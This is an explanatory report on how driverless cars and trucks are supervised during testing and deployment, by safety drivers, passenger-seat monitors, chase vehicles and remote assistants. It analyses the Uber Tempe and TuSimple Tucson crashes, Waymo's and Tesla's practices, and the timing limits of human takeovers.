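# Chase Cars, Safety Drivers and Remote Driving: How Driverless Vehicles Are Supervised Before They Run Alone

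## What a supervisor has to do, and where that person can be

A driverless vehicle is a car or truck that software steers, brakes and accelerates with no human driver. Robotaxis carry paying passengers this way in several cities in the United States and China, and a smaller number of trucks haul freight. Before a company lets such a vehicle run alone, people watch it drive and step in when the software goes wrong. These supervisors can sit behind the wheel, in another seat, in a second vehicle on the same road, or at a desk hundreds of miles away. Where they sit limits what they can see and what they can make the vehicle do.

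A car described as "driverless" may still have a supervisor outside it. Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that on January 22, 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, with "no safety monitor in the car". That was literally true, but a rider's video showed another car following the robotaxi. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, concluded that the monitors had moved into the second car. This is likely but unconfirmed, because Tesla had not explained that car's purpose.

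Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, also runs cars with an empty driver's seat, and nobody follows them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines. The staff answer questions that a car's software sends them, and do not watch the cars continuously.

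Calling a car "unsupervised" claims more than saying there is "no one in the car". It means that no person, on board or elsewhere, has the job of noticing and correcting a driving error as it happens. The Waymo car meets both descriptions. The Austin car met only "no one in the car" if the people behind it were there to intervene, yet Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called the January cars unsupervised. The two ideas were still being confused in July, when *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) used Tesla's word for the miles, while CTV News described the same 380,000 as rides without an in-vehicle safety monitor. A mile driven with a chase car behind would count under CTV's wording but should not count under Tesla's.

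Outsiders cannot easily tell by looking whether someone is supervising a car remotely. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* covered a crowdsourced project that logged 170 Austin rides over two weeks in the summer of 2026, none with a monitor on board. This is good evidence that nobody was supervising from inside those cars, but it doesn't show whether somebody was watching from a desk.

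### The system and its limits

The usual vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) sets out what J3016 counts as the driving task. The task includes steering and speed control, as well as detecting, recognizing and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning maneuvers, and making the vehicle conspicuous to others.

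An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that perform this whole task within set conditions. Those conditions, called the *operational design domain*, are the roads, speeds, weather and hours the company built the system for. A system built for dry city streets is outside its domain in a snowstorm.

When the system cannot continue, it should bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state, ideally out of traffic. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office, for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), that their vehicles often do this when they cannot reach remote staff in time, typically by pulling to the side of the road. The office objected that this assumes the vehicle can get to the roadside without help. A supervisor's stop button raises a similar problem, because it can end a driving error but leave the car stopped in a live lane,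 which may not be safer.

A company that labels its system SAE Level 4 claims that the system can perform the entire driving task within its operational design domain, and reach a minimal risk condition when necessary, without a human driver supervising. The label describes the system's design and doesn't specify who is watching it on a given day. Phil Koopman points out in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that companies sometimes test Level 4 features with a person driving manually, and run them with remote advisers and incident crews.

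### Four steps, and a short clock

To prevent a crash, a supervisor must see the hazard, judge that the system will not handle it, and act, and the action must take effect in time. Shi and colleagues use a similar breakdown for remote operators (sense, plan, act), adapted from a general model of how people process information. Judging is a separate step here because an ordinary driver never has to do it. A supervisor who sees a pedestrian has to work out whether the software has detected the same pedestrian, while a driver would simply brake.

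Suppose a car is traveling at 30 mph, or 13.4 meters per second, when a pedestrian steps out 50 meters ahead. Hard braking at 7 m/s² stops the car in about 13 meters, so the brakes have to take effect within the first 37 meters, which the car covers in 2.8 seconds.

Now suppose the system normally brakes gently for pedestrians, at 3 m/s². Gentle braking needs 30 meters, so a working system would not begin to slow the car until it had covered the first 20 meters, about 1.5 seconds in. Until then, the car behaves the same whether the system is working or has missed the pedestrian. That leaves 1.3 seconds for the supervisor to notice that the car is not slowing, decide to intervene, and press a control, and for the brakes to respond.

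The supervisor can brake as soon as they see the pedestrian. This is safer for the pedestrian, but it causes some unnecessary stops, which can surprise the traffic behind, and it prevents the company from learning what the system would have done. A screen showing which objects the software has detected would help, although the software may detect a pedestrian and still not brake.

Every supervision arrangement changes at least one of the four steps. A safety driver behind the wheel has an ordinary driver's view and controls, but must also judge the system. Someone in the passenger seat sees nearly as much but can usually do less. People in a chase vehicle can see the robotaxi's behavior well, but the robotaxi obstructs their view of the road ahead, and any command they send has to cross a radio link. A remote supervisor sees only what the cameras and the connection deliver, after a delay,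 and there is a further delay when a command is sent back.

### Who counts as a supervisor

Job titles are a poor guide here, and Koopman proposes sorting people by what they are there to do. His list has six roles, each of which a person can fill on site or remotely:

- An operator continuously controls at least one part of the vehicle's motion, such as steering.
- A supervisor monitors the automated driving and intervenes when needed, whether or not the system has signaled trouble.
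- A decider answers a specific question from the system, such as whether a traffic light is red or green, or approves a maneuver that it proposes.
- A responder takes over the problem when normal operation has broken down: a stuck car, a collision, a police officer at the window.
- Standby staff wait, alert enough to step into another role within the time it requires.
- A maintainer charges, cleans, repairs and diagnoses the vehicle.

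One person can hold several of these roles, and someone alone in a vehicle may have to hold all of them. The boundary between decider and responder depends on how open the question is. Someone asked "Is that a school bus?" is making a decision, while someone who has to work out what to do next is handling an incident.

Koopman calls a person a supervisor if they have to notice problems themselves, and a decider if the system has to notice the problem and send them a request to answer. The distinction doesn't depend on equipment, so a remote supervisor may have a replica steering wheel and pedals, a touchscreen or a single red stop button.

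By this test, Waymo's remote staff are not supervisors when they answer requests, which matches Waymo's own description. Tesla's remote operators are harder to classify. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that they can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Anyone doing that is an operator at the time, but being able to drive a car slowly on occasion doesn't establish whether anyone watches the cars the rest of the time. Waymo reported giving some of its American staff a much more limited ability, to prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a travel lane. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, they had used it only in training.

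The test also shows that an arrangement without supervisors depends on a system that can detect when something has gone wrong. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a crash in San Francisco in which a robotaxi from Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, struck a pedestrian. The car sent a crash alert to its remote center but did not wait for an answer. Its software misdiagnosed the crash and started a pull-over maneuver with the pedestrian trapped underneath, dragging the person about 20 feet before the vehicle shut down. The remote staff had no chance to intervene. Pulling over is normally how a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, but here it caused further injury.

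### "Assistant" or "driver"

Companies call the people who answer such requests remote assistants, and they insist that these assistants do not drive. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, wrote in a 2023 best-practice document that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the driving task. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, said the same in a letter published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, and added that the automated driving system remains responsible for the vehicle's behavior. On this view, a remote assistant gives advice that the software can reject. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the senator that its vehicle would not act on outdated guidance that conflicted with reality or posed a safety risk.

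Koopman thinks this is a way of avoiding accountability. He argues that there is no point in asking a person a question unless the answer can change what the vehicle does, and that a person whose answer does change it has helped to cause the result. He cites a Waymo car that went through a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider with a green light fell, apparently reacting to the car, and there were no reports of injuries.

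The software can fail to filter out bad advice. In a later case recounted by Senator Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. One case is not enough to show how often the filter fails, and all seven companies that the office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

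The industry is right that remote advisers do not supervise the cars. A person who waits for a question is not watching the road, so it would be a mistake to count Waymo's 70 advisers as a safety net for 3,000 cars. But Koopman has the better argument that advisers do some of the driving, and J3016 supports it. Under that standard, classifying objects is part of the driving task, so a person who tells a waiting car that the light is green has done a small part of that task.

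The standard's two definitions do not separate the cases cleanly either. Remote assistance is "event-driven" information or advice given to a driverless vehicle in a situation it cannot manage. Remote driving is performing "part or all" of the driving task in real time. The green-light answer arguably fits both. Shi and colleagues try to resolve this overlap by looking at how the vehicle's software processes what the remote person sends. This distinction is sensible, but an outsider would need to know the system's architecture to apply it.

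### Where the person can be

Companies' documents use the same words with different meanings. Under J3016, a "remote driver" can be inside the vehicle, as long as that person is not in the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls. Shi and colleagues found that one framework uses "remote management" to cover remote driving, monitoring and assistance, while another uses it only for work unrelated to driving, such as dispatching. When comparing documents, it is safer to ask what the person can see and which controls the person has.

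The standard picture of how testing progresses includes little about supervision. *Automated Ride Hailing* (Young, Duvall and Lott, 2025), a presentation from an American national laboratory, has a slide that goes from public roads with a safety driver to a closed pool of riders and then to the general public. After the safety driver leaves, the stages show who may ride but not who is watching, and there is no stage for a chase vehicle or a remote supervisor.

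Companies do not all move through the same positions, and one company can use two at once. Before January 2026, Tesla's monitors sat in the passenger seat in Austin and in the driver's seat in San Francisco, with access to a kill switch, according to The Verge's *Tesla is finally doing unsupervised robotaxi rides*. The table gives the typical viewpoint and control authority (what the person can make the vehicle do) for each position. Control authority varies most between companies for chase vehicles and remote supervision.

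| Configuration | Viewpoint | Control authority |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Direct view through the windshield and mirrors | Steer, brake, accelerate and stop |
| Passenger seat | Direct view through the windshield, with mirrors set for the other seat | Usually stop only |
| Rear seat, or sleeper cab (the bunk area behind a truck's seats) | Partial view past the front seats; little direct view from the bunk | None, or stop only |
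| Lead vehicle | The road before the driverless vehicle reaches it; the vehicle itself only in mirrors or a rear camera | Advise, by reporting hazards |
| Chase vehicle | The driverless vehicle from behind, with part of the road ahead hidden | None, a remote stop, or in principle replica driving controls |
| Remote supervision | Camera and sensor feeds over a data link, watched continuously | From a stop button to a wheel and pedals |
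| Remote driving | Camera and sensor feeds over a data link | Steer, brake and accelerate over the link |

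## A safety driver behind the wheel

Companies usually start road testing with a safety driver, a trained employee in the driver's seat. The job is harder than driving because the safety driver only watches for most of a shift but must recognize the few moments when the software is about to make a mistake.

### How a takeover works

Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, are the best-documented example because one of them killed a pedestrian in 2018 and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an operator started the automated driving system by pulling up a red knob on the center console and pressing a button behind it. Braking, steering, accelerating, pushing the knob back down or unbuckling the seat belt switched the system off immediately.

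When a safety driver takes over by steering, the system usually disengages once a sensor detects that the torque, or twisting force, on the wheel has passed a set level. If that level is too low, a resting hand can switch the system off by accident, and if it is too high, the driver has to overpower the steering motor in an emergency.

The system can also hand control back to the operator. In Uber's car, a warning sounded before a planned handover, such as one at the edge of the mapped area. After a sudden fault, the warning sounded only as the system switched off. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, a handover alert sounded and the operator took control 3 seconds later. Uber told its operators to hold their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, which shortens the movement needed to take over but doesn't help them notice a problem.

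Some test vehicles carry a second person. In Uber's two-person crews, an "event tagger" in the passenger seat followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual, so the driver could keep looking at the road. The tagger could also call out a hazard, and would notice if the driver picked up a phone. Because the driver still has to hear a warning, understand it and act, a second person helps more by keeping the driver attentive over a long shift than by warning of a crash about to happen.

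### Why watching is hard

The longer people watch for a rare signal, the more often they miss it. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s by having people watch a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour.

People also check a machine less carefully when it seldom fails, a related problem called *automation complacency*. The NTSB found consistent evidence of this in aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring. Better software therefore makes the safety driver's job harder. Suppose a car averages 20 mph and needs its driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles. A driver who spends 30 hours a week at the wheel would intervene about once every four months, and might have a second or two to do it.

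Experiments rarely reproduce that wait. For *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers at Delft University of Technology put people in a driving simulator and gave them the n-back task, a memory test in which a person compares each new item with one from a few steps earlier. Each participant took over driving nine times. The request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, when the car was 7 seconds from a collision. This setup tests how a person busy with another task returns to driving, but not how someone performs after spending an hour watching a car drive without trouble.

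*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) examines smells and sounds as alerts for drivers to take over from an automated system. Participants first monitored the road through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving, because having too little to do for a long time can cause a sleepiness called *passive fatigue*. The researchers did not assume that everyone was equally tired by the end. They also cautioned that drivers who take over quickly can still do it badly, by braking abruptly or swerving.

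The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reported an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across studies, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. It also cited 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' vehicles, with means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. People generally take over faster when the situation is urgent, and a demanding side task slows them down.

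Takeover studies commonly measure reaction time from the moment the car requests a takeover, but a safety driver often gets no request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) used real-world driving data, in which many takeovers that drivers began themselves had no alert. The researchers therefore timed the driver's first action relative to the moment the system disengaged. This measure leaves out the time the driver needed to notice that something was wrong.

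In the earlier example of a car at 30 mph that fails to slow for a pedestrian, a supervisor who waited to see whether the system would brake had 1.3 seconds to recognize the failure and respond, so even an attentive driver could easily be too late.

### Tempe, March 2018

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking a bicycle across a Tempe road at night, away from any crosswalk, when Uber's modified Volvo hit her at 39 mph. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, and its operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

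| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down toward the phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Registers an object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
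| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The software dropped an object's movement history each time it reclassified the object, so it did not detect that Herzberg was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop false alarms from causing violent braking. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began, though only she could brake hard while it lasted, which was most of the final 1.2 seconds. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely.

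Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The factory system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, started braking at 1.4 seconds, and avoided her in 17 of the 20.

An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. The car came out of a curve about 243 feet from her, 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it before it reached her. That limit looks cautious, because full braking from 44 mph takes about 70 feet, so by distance alone the driver had roughly 2.7 seconds to start braking. The operator looked up about one second before impact, too late to stop.

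She had been looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on that trip. On the first loop of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

Uber cut its crews from two people to one in the fall of 2017, after fitting a tablet that made tagging easier. The company said the change let it run more test vehicles. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise used two people. The NTSB concluded that the cut removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do.

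Uber's cameras could have exposed the problem, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and fired nine of them. The true number of violators was probably higher, since Uber usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation. Nobody had reported the Tempe operator, who had recently received a performance award.

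The board named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The operator broke a clear rule, but the board's evidence makes Uber's share of the blame look larger than "contributing" suggests, because Uber relied on one person to respond to emergencies and rarely checked whether that person was watching the road.

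### Tucson, April 2022

Even an attentive safety driver can run out of time to prevent a crash. TuSimple had already run a truck with nobody aboard by April 6, 2022, when one of its trucks was traveling at 65 mph on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and an engineer in the cab. According to an internal company report cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it, and the truck carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. It cut across the highway and hit a concrete barrier, but nobody was hurt.

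In *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022), Koopman judged that the driver reacted as quickly as anyone could realistically hope. A video of the crash supports this. According to The Drive's *TuSimple’s Self-Driving Semi Truck Crash Veers Into Renewed Scrutiny*, the wheel jerked left and the driver frantically turned it back, but by then the truck had nearly reached the barrier.

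These accounts don't give the time between the swerve and the impact, but it can be roughly estimated. If the truck had 6 meters of road to its left and accelerated sideways at 3 m/s², not far below what would tip a loaded truck, it would reach the barrier in 2 seconds. To avoid the barrier by turning equally hard to the right, the driver would have to be turning by the time the truck had moved 3 meters sideways, 1.4 seconds after the swerve began. That is about half the average takeover time in the 2025 review.

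A safety driver can step in when the system fails to respond to something visible well in advance, as in Tempe, but engineers had to prevent a sudden wrong action like the truck's sharp turn in Tucson in the software. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Journal that the truck should not have engaged when the system was not working, should have ignored commands more than a few hundredths of a second old, and should never have turned that sharply at 65 mph. TuSimple grounded its fleet and added automatic system checks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022).

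TuSimple blamed human error. Construction Equipment's *Autonomous Truck Crashes on I10 During Test Run* (2022) quoted its statement that the operators had "incorrectly reengaged" the system. Koopman replied that people never follow procedures perfectly, so a company shouldn't rely on procedure alone to prevent something this dangerous. He is right, because the software turned the wheel, even though a person's mistake started the sequence. The engineer's presence didn't help either, since by TuSimple's account both people took part in the failed attempt to engage the system.

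The Journal reported that TuSimple's safety drivers had warned managers that turning the wheel did not always switch the system off, and that managers dismissed the warnings. It is unknown whether this problem affected the Tucson crash. TuSimple (2023) announced that the federal trucking regulator had closed its investigation without penalties.

### Procedures for keeping a driver ready

Two documents set out most of the accepted practice. The first is AVSC (2019), which the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) issued eleven days before the NTSB adopted its Tempe report. The second is SAE International's J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020). The current edition, from December 2020, incorporates the AVSC guidance. It covers only test drivers inside the vehicle, because SAE thought too little was known about remote ones.

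Together with the changes Uber made after the crash, these documents suggest the following procedure:

1. Select licensed drivers with at least three years' experience, no serious moving violations in the past three years, and a habit of expecting the system to fail. AVSC adds a driving test, a drug screen and a criminal background check.
2. Train them on a closed course with injected faults. Trainers deliberately degrade the system, or give it a situation beyond its abilities, so that trainees learn what failure looks like and practice taking over. Simulators can cover the most dangerous cases. AVSC says never to inject faults on public roads.
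3. Pair novices with experienced testers, as SAE International (2020) advises, and keep at least two people aboard during early testing. Each should have defined tasks, and either should be free to raise a concern.
4. Brief the crew before a trip on software changes, known limitations, the route and the weather.
5. Set maximum hours in writing, with a 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline. Shorten the interval for difficult roads or tired drivers.
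6. Ban personal phones for everyone aboard while the system is driving, and point a camera at the driver. The camera system should sound an alert when the driver looks away. If it can't, someone should review the recordings regularly.
7. Write down when to take over, and don't penalize drivers for doing it early.

Operator selection probably matters least. The NTSB ruled out licensing, experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the Tempe crash, and the operator had completed a three-week course. Fault training teaches people to recognize failures, but trainees on a closed course know that failures are coming, so passing doesn't show how well they will watch after a month without one.

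Little evidence supports the two-hour interval. AVSC acknowledged a lack of definitive research on shift limits for test drivers and pointed companies to the rules for pilots, truck drivers and train crews, which allow 8 to 12 hours. Since researchers use 20 minutes of monotonous driving to study passive fatigue, two hours is probably generous. Before the crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving. Afterward it limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2, which is a better starting point.

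Uber's new cameras chimed when a driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. If a chime had sounded three seconds into the operator's last downward look in Tempe, she would have had about three seconds left to avoid the crash, which might have been enough. An alert 23 minutes earlier, during the 26.5-second look, would have been more useful because a supervisor could have ended the trip. But cameras only record where a driver is looking, and people can stare at the road while thinking about something else.

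Uber expected its operators to take over only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. This rule encourages late takeovers, as does counting takeovers against a system's readiness. A safer rule is for drivers to brake whenever they would already be braking if they were driving themselves. This causes some unnecessary stops, but engineers can simulate the scene afterward to see what the software would have done. Uber simulated the Tempe crash and found that a later version of its software would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

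Compliance with the AVSC guidance is voluntary, so outsiders need evidence that a company follows it. In 2021 AVSC announced that the certification body TÜV SÜD had audited how Argo AI, a developer that has since closed, selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. Individual drivers can now seek certification too, through an examination by certified examiners set out in SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (July 2026). A certificate shows a driver's skill on the day of the test, so the company still has to check that the driver pays attention on routine drives.

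### Is it as safe as ordinary driving?

After the Tucson crash, TuSimple said its record was many times better than that of manually driven trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the company counted one on-road incident it was responsible for in 7.2 million miles, and compared this with more than 500,000 crashes a year involving large trucks. The comparison is poor because it sets crashes that TuSimple caused against all large-truck crashes, whoever caused them, and gives no mileage for the other trucks. One crash is also too few to estimate the underlying rate reliably, and that rate could plausibly be five times higher.

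If the system makes *f* dangerous errors per million miles, each of which would cause a crash if nobody corrected it, and the safety driver misses a share *m* of them, testing causes *f* × *m* crashes per million miles. Testing is at least as safe as ordinary driving if that product is no greater than the rate at which ordinary drivers cause crashes.

Suppose ordinary drivers cause 2 crashes per million miles. To match that rate with a system that makes 1,000 dangerous errors in that distance, a safety driver can miss only 1 in 500. If an update cuts the errors to 200, but the driver, with less to do, starts missing 1 in 50, the crash rate doubles to 4 per million miles. These figures are invented, but they show how testing can become more dangerous as the software improves.

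The formula leaves out crashes that other drivers cause by running into the test car, and crashes that happen during a takeover. Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In one of the other four, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car.

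A safety driver can therefore make testing about as safe as ordinary driving, but only under certain conditions. Errors must develop slowly enough for a person to catch, so the software has to block sudden ones, such as a sharp turn at highway speed. The override must work every time. The driver must pay attention, and someone must check that they do. Leaving the vehicle's factory emergency braking on gives some protection when the driver fails. Uber's cars lacked the check on drivers and the factory braking, and TuSimple's truck lacked the block on sudden errors.

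Several signs suggest that the arrangement has stopped working:

- Camera footage shows long or frequent looks away from the road, or nobody is reviewing it.
- Takeovers are happening later, with harder braking and smaller gaps.
- The second crew member keeps spotting hazards before the driver does.
- Drivers report that the wheel or brake failed to switch the system off, and testing continues.
- Drivers have gone weeks without a takeover, on the road or in practice.
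- The company cuts crews or lengthens shifts because nothing has gone wrong, without evidence that its drivers are still attentive.

Any of these is a reason to make the test easier to supervise. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and drove them only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

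## Moving the person to the passenger seat, the back seat or the sleeper cab

Once a company trusts its software, it can move the employee out of the driver's seat before taking them out of the vehicle. In a robotaxi, the employee usually moves to the front passenger seat and becomes a safety monitor, while in a truck they may ride in the sleeper cab. In either position, they normally can't steer or accelerate and have, at most, a way to stop the vehicle.

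A monitor in the passenger seat cannot steer around an obstacle, accelerate out of the way, or brake lightly. The gap on the far side of the car is also hard to judge from there.

Moving the person out of the driver's seat shows the company how the car performs when nobody can make small corrections, and how people behave when that seat is empty. Riders may distrust the car or test its limits. Police officers must work out whom to talk to, and drivers at a junction can't make eye contact with anyone. Cruise kept a person aboard partly because of public reaction. *A secret weapon for self-driving car startups* (Jin, 2021) quoted a spokesman who called self-driving a "trust race" as well as a tech race, and said that humans in the test cars helped build that trust.

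Even with the driver's seat vacant, the employee's presence limits what the company can learn about how people will treat an empty car. A nervous rider can ask the employee what is going on, and an officer can knock on the passenger window. Someone in a truck's sleeper cab is much harder to see from outside, so that position allows a better test of how other drivers react.

Cruise began running five cars this way at night in San Francisco in October 2020, with a person in the front seat who could stop the car at any point. By August 2021 Pony.ai, a robotaxi company testing in California, had an operator in the passenger seat with a red stop button. Its chief executive, James Peng, told Jin that the operator would leave the car the following year, when the company planned to open a ride service, and that a remote operator would keep monitoring the vehicles.

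### What a stop button can and cannot do

A stop button works well when the car can avoid a danger ahead by stopping, such as when it is about to run a red light or has not reacted to traffic braking in front. A former Waymo test driver told Jin that they intervened roughly 30 times a day in San Francisco in 2021, including when the car braked too slowly for red lights and for vehicles that stopped abruptly. A button could have dealt with many of those cases, but a car that needs 30 interventions a day should still have someone behind the wheel.

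The button does much less against a steering error. If the people aboard TuSimple's truck in Tucson had only been able to press a button, and the brakes had come on at 5 m/s² one second into the truck's 2-second swerve, it would still have hit the barrier at more than 50 mph.

Stopping sometimes creates the danger. A car crossing a railroad at 15 mph that needs 12 meters to clear the tracks will be across in under 2 seconds if it keeps going. If the monitor sees a train and presses the stop button just after the car has entered the crossing, hard braking stops the car in about 3 meters, on the rails. A safety driver would accelerate, but a monitor with only a stop button has to press it before the car reaches the crossing or not at all. The same applies to a left turn across oncoming traffic.

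Speed matters most when a heavy vehicle is following. Suppose a loaded truck is 1.5 seconds behind a robotaxi. The truck's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the truck can brake at 5 m/s². The robotaxi's stop button could command either hard braking at 7 m/s² or gentle braking at 3 m/s². The table compares a city street with a highway.

| | 25 mph | 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi's stopping distance, hard braking | 9 m | 60 m |
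| Robotaxi's stopping distance, gentle braking | 21 m | 141 m |
| Speed at which the truck hits the robotaxi after a hard stop | 13 mph | 35 mph |
| Speed at which the truck hits it after a gentle stop | No collision | No collision |

On the city street, a gentle stop takes 12 meters more than a hard one and prevents the truck from hitting the robotaxi. On the highway it takes about 80 meters more, which may be more than the hazard ahead allows. The robotaxi then has to stop hard and risks a collision with nearly seven times the energy of the one in the city. A person with a brake pedal can watch the mirror and brake at a rate in between, or change lanes, whereas a simple button makes the car brake however its designers chose in advance.

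The danger continues after the car has stopped. A driver approaching from behind at 65 mph, also with a 1.5-second reaction and hard braking, needs about 104 meters to stop before hitting it, compared with 26 meters at 25 mph. Most drivers on a quiet street will see a stationary car in time, but some drivers coming over the crest of a hill on a highway will not.

Even a slow street can be a bad place to stop. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, relayed a law firm's account of a stalled, empty Waymo that got in the way of fire engines heading to a fatal gas explosion in Dallas. A monitor aboard could have helped only by climbing into the driver's seat and moving the car. A bill in Congress, which had not advanced when Walford wrote, would have required companies to clear an emergency scene within two minutes.

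Peng and the Cruise spokesman described what their companies' controls did only in general terms. Anyone specifying or assessing a stop control needs more detail:

- Does it stop the car in its lane, or start a pull-over? A pull-over takes longer and relies on the same software that may have just gone wrong.
- How hard does it brake, and does that change with speed or with what is behind?
- Does it still work when the driving computer has frozen?
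- Can the monitor cancel it and let the car continue?
- Who moves the car afterward, and how long does that take?

A control that can only stop the car is also harder to decide to use, because pressing it halts the ride, perhaps with a paying passenger in the back and a line of traffic behind. A monitor who isn't sure will probably wait a little longer than a safety driver, who can slow down without interrupting the ride. Since a supervisor may have little more than a second to act, that hesitation could use up all the time available.

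### Tesla's monitors change seats

Tesla's Austin service, which opened in June 2025, put employees in the front passenger seat with a finger on a button that would stop the car. At first the cars kept to slower surface streets. On September 1 the service expanded onto highways, and a rider posted video of a Tesla employee in the driver's seat. An article from the trade site Electrek, republished by Newsio, gave two possible reasons for the move.

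One was speed. Electrek thought the passenger seat was only slightly less safe than the driver's seat on surface streets, and the figures above support that. At highway speed, though, the employee needs to be able to steer and choose how hard to brake.

The other was legal. A Texas law on automated vehicles took effect the same day and required a driverless system to qualify as SAE Level 4 or 5. Electrek argued that no system with human oversight can qualify, and that moving the employee behind the wheel turned Tesla's service back into Level 2, in which a human driver is responsible and the software assists.

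The legal explanation is weaker, because an SAE level describes a system's design, which doesn't change when an employee changes seats. The new law also covered surface streets, yet The Verge later wrote that Austin's monitors sat in the passenger seat until January 2026. If Tesla moved them only for highway trips, speed is the more likely reason. But Electrek quoted no explanation from Tesla, and the company may have had both reasons.

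### What the monitors could have prevented

Tesla's crash reports give some idea of how much a safety monitor can do. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. Tesla at first kept its descriptions of the crashes confidential. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, published 17 of them in full. All 17 mention a safety monitor in the car but don't specify which seat the monitor was in. A remote operator was driving in two of the crashes. The other 15 are grouped below.

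| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed | Could a stop button have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit a stationary Tesla | 6 | 0 mph | No |
| Another vehicle hit a moving Tesla | 2 | 2 and 6 mph | Probably not |
| The Tesla touched a fixed or parked object | 5 | 1 to 18 mph | Yes, if the monitor saw it coming |
| A tire punctured and the car then hit a curb | 1 | 17 mph | Perhaps, by stopping in the lane instead |
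| A dog ran into the car's path | 1 | 27 mph | Unclear |

In eight of the 15, someone else ran into the Tesla, and in five of those the other vehicle hit it from behind. A monitor with a button can do nothing about an SUV creeping into the back of a car at a red light, and a safety driver could do little more. In one case, the Tesla had stopped to yield, then crept forward at 2 mph, and an SUV hit it. The monitor reported minor pain and sought a medical evaluation. Stopping again would not have prevented the collision and may have made it more likely.

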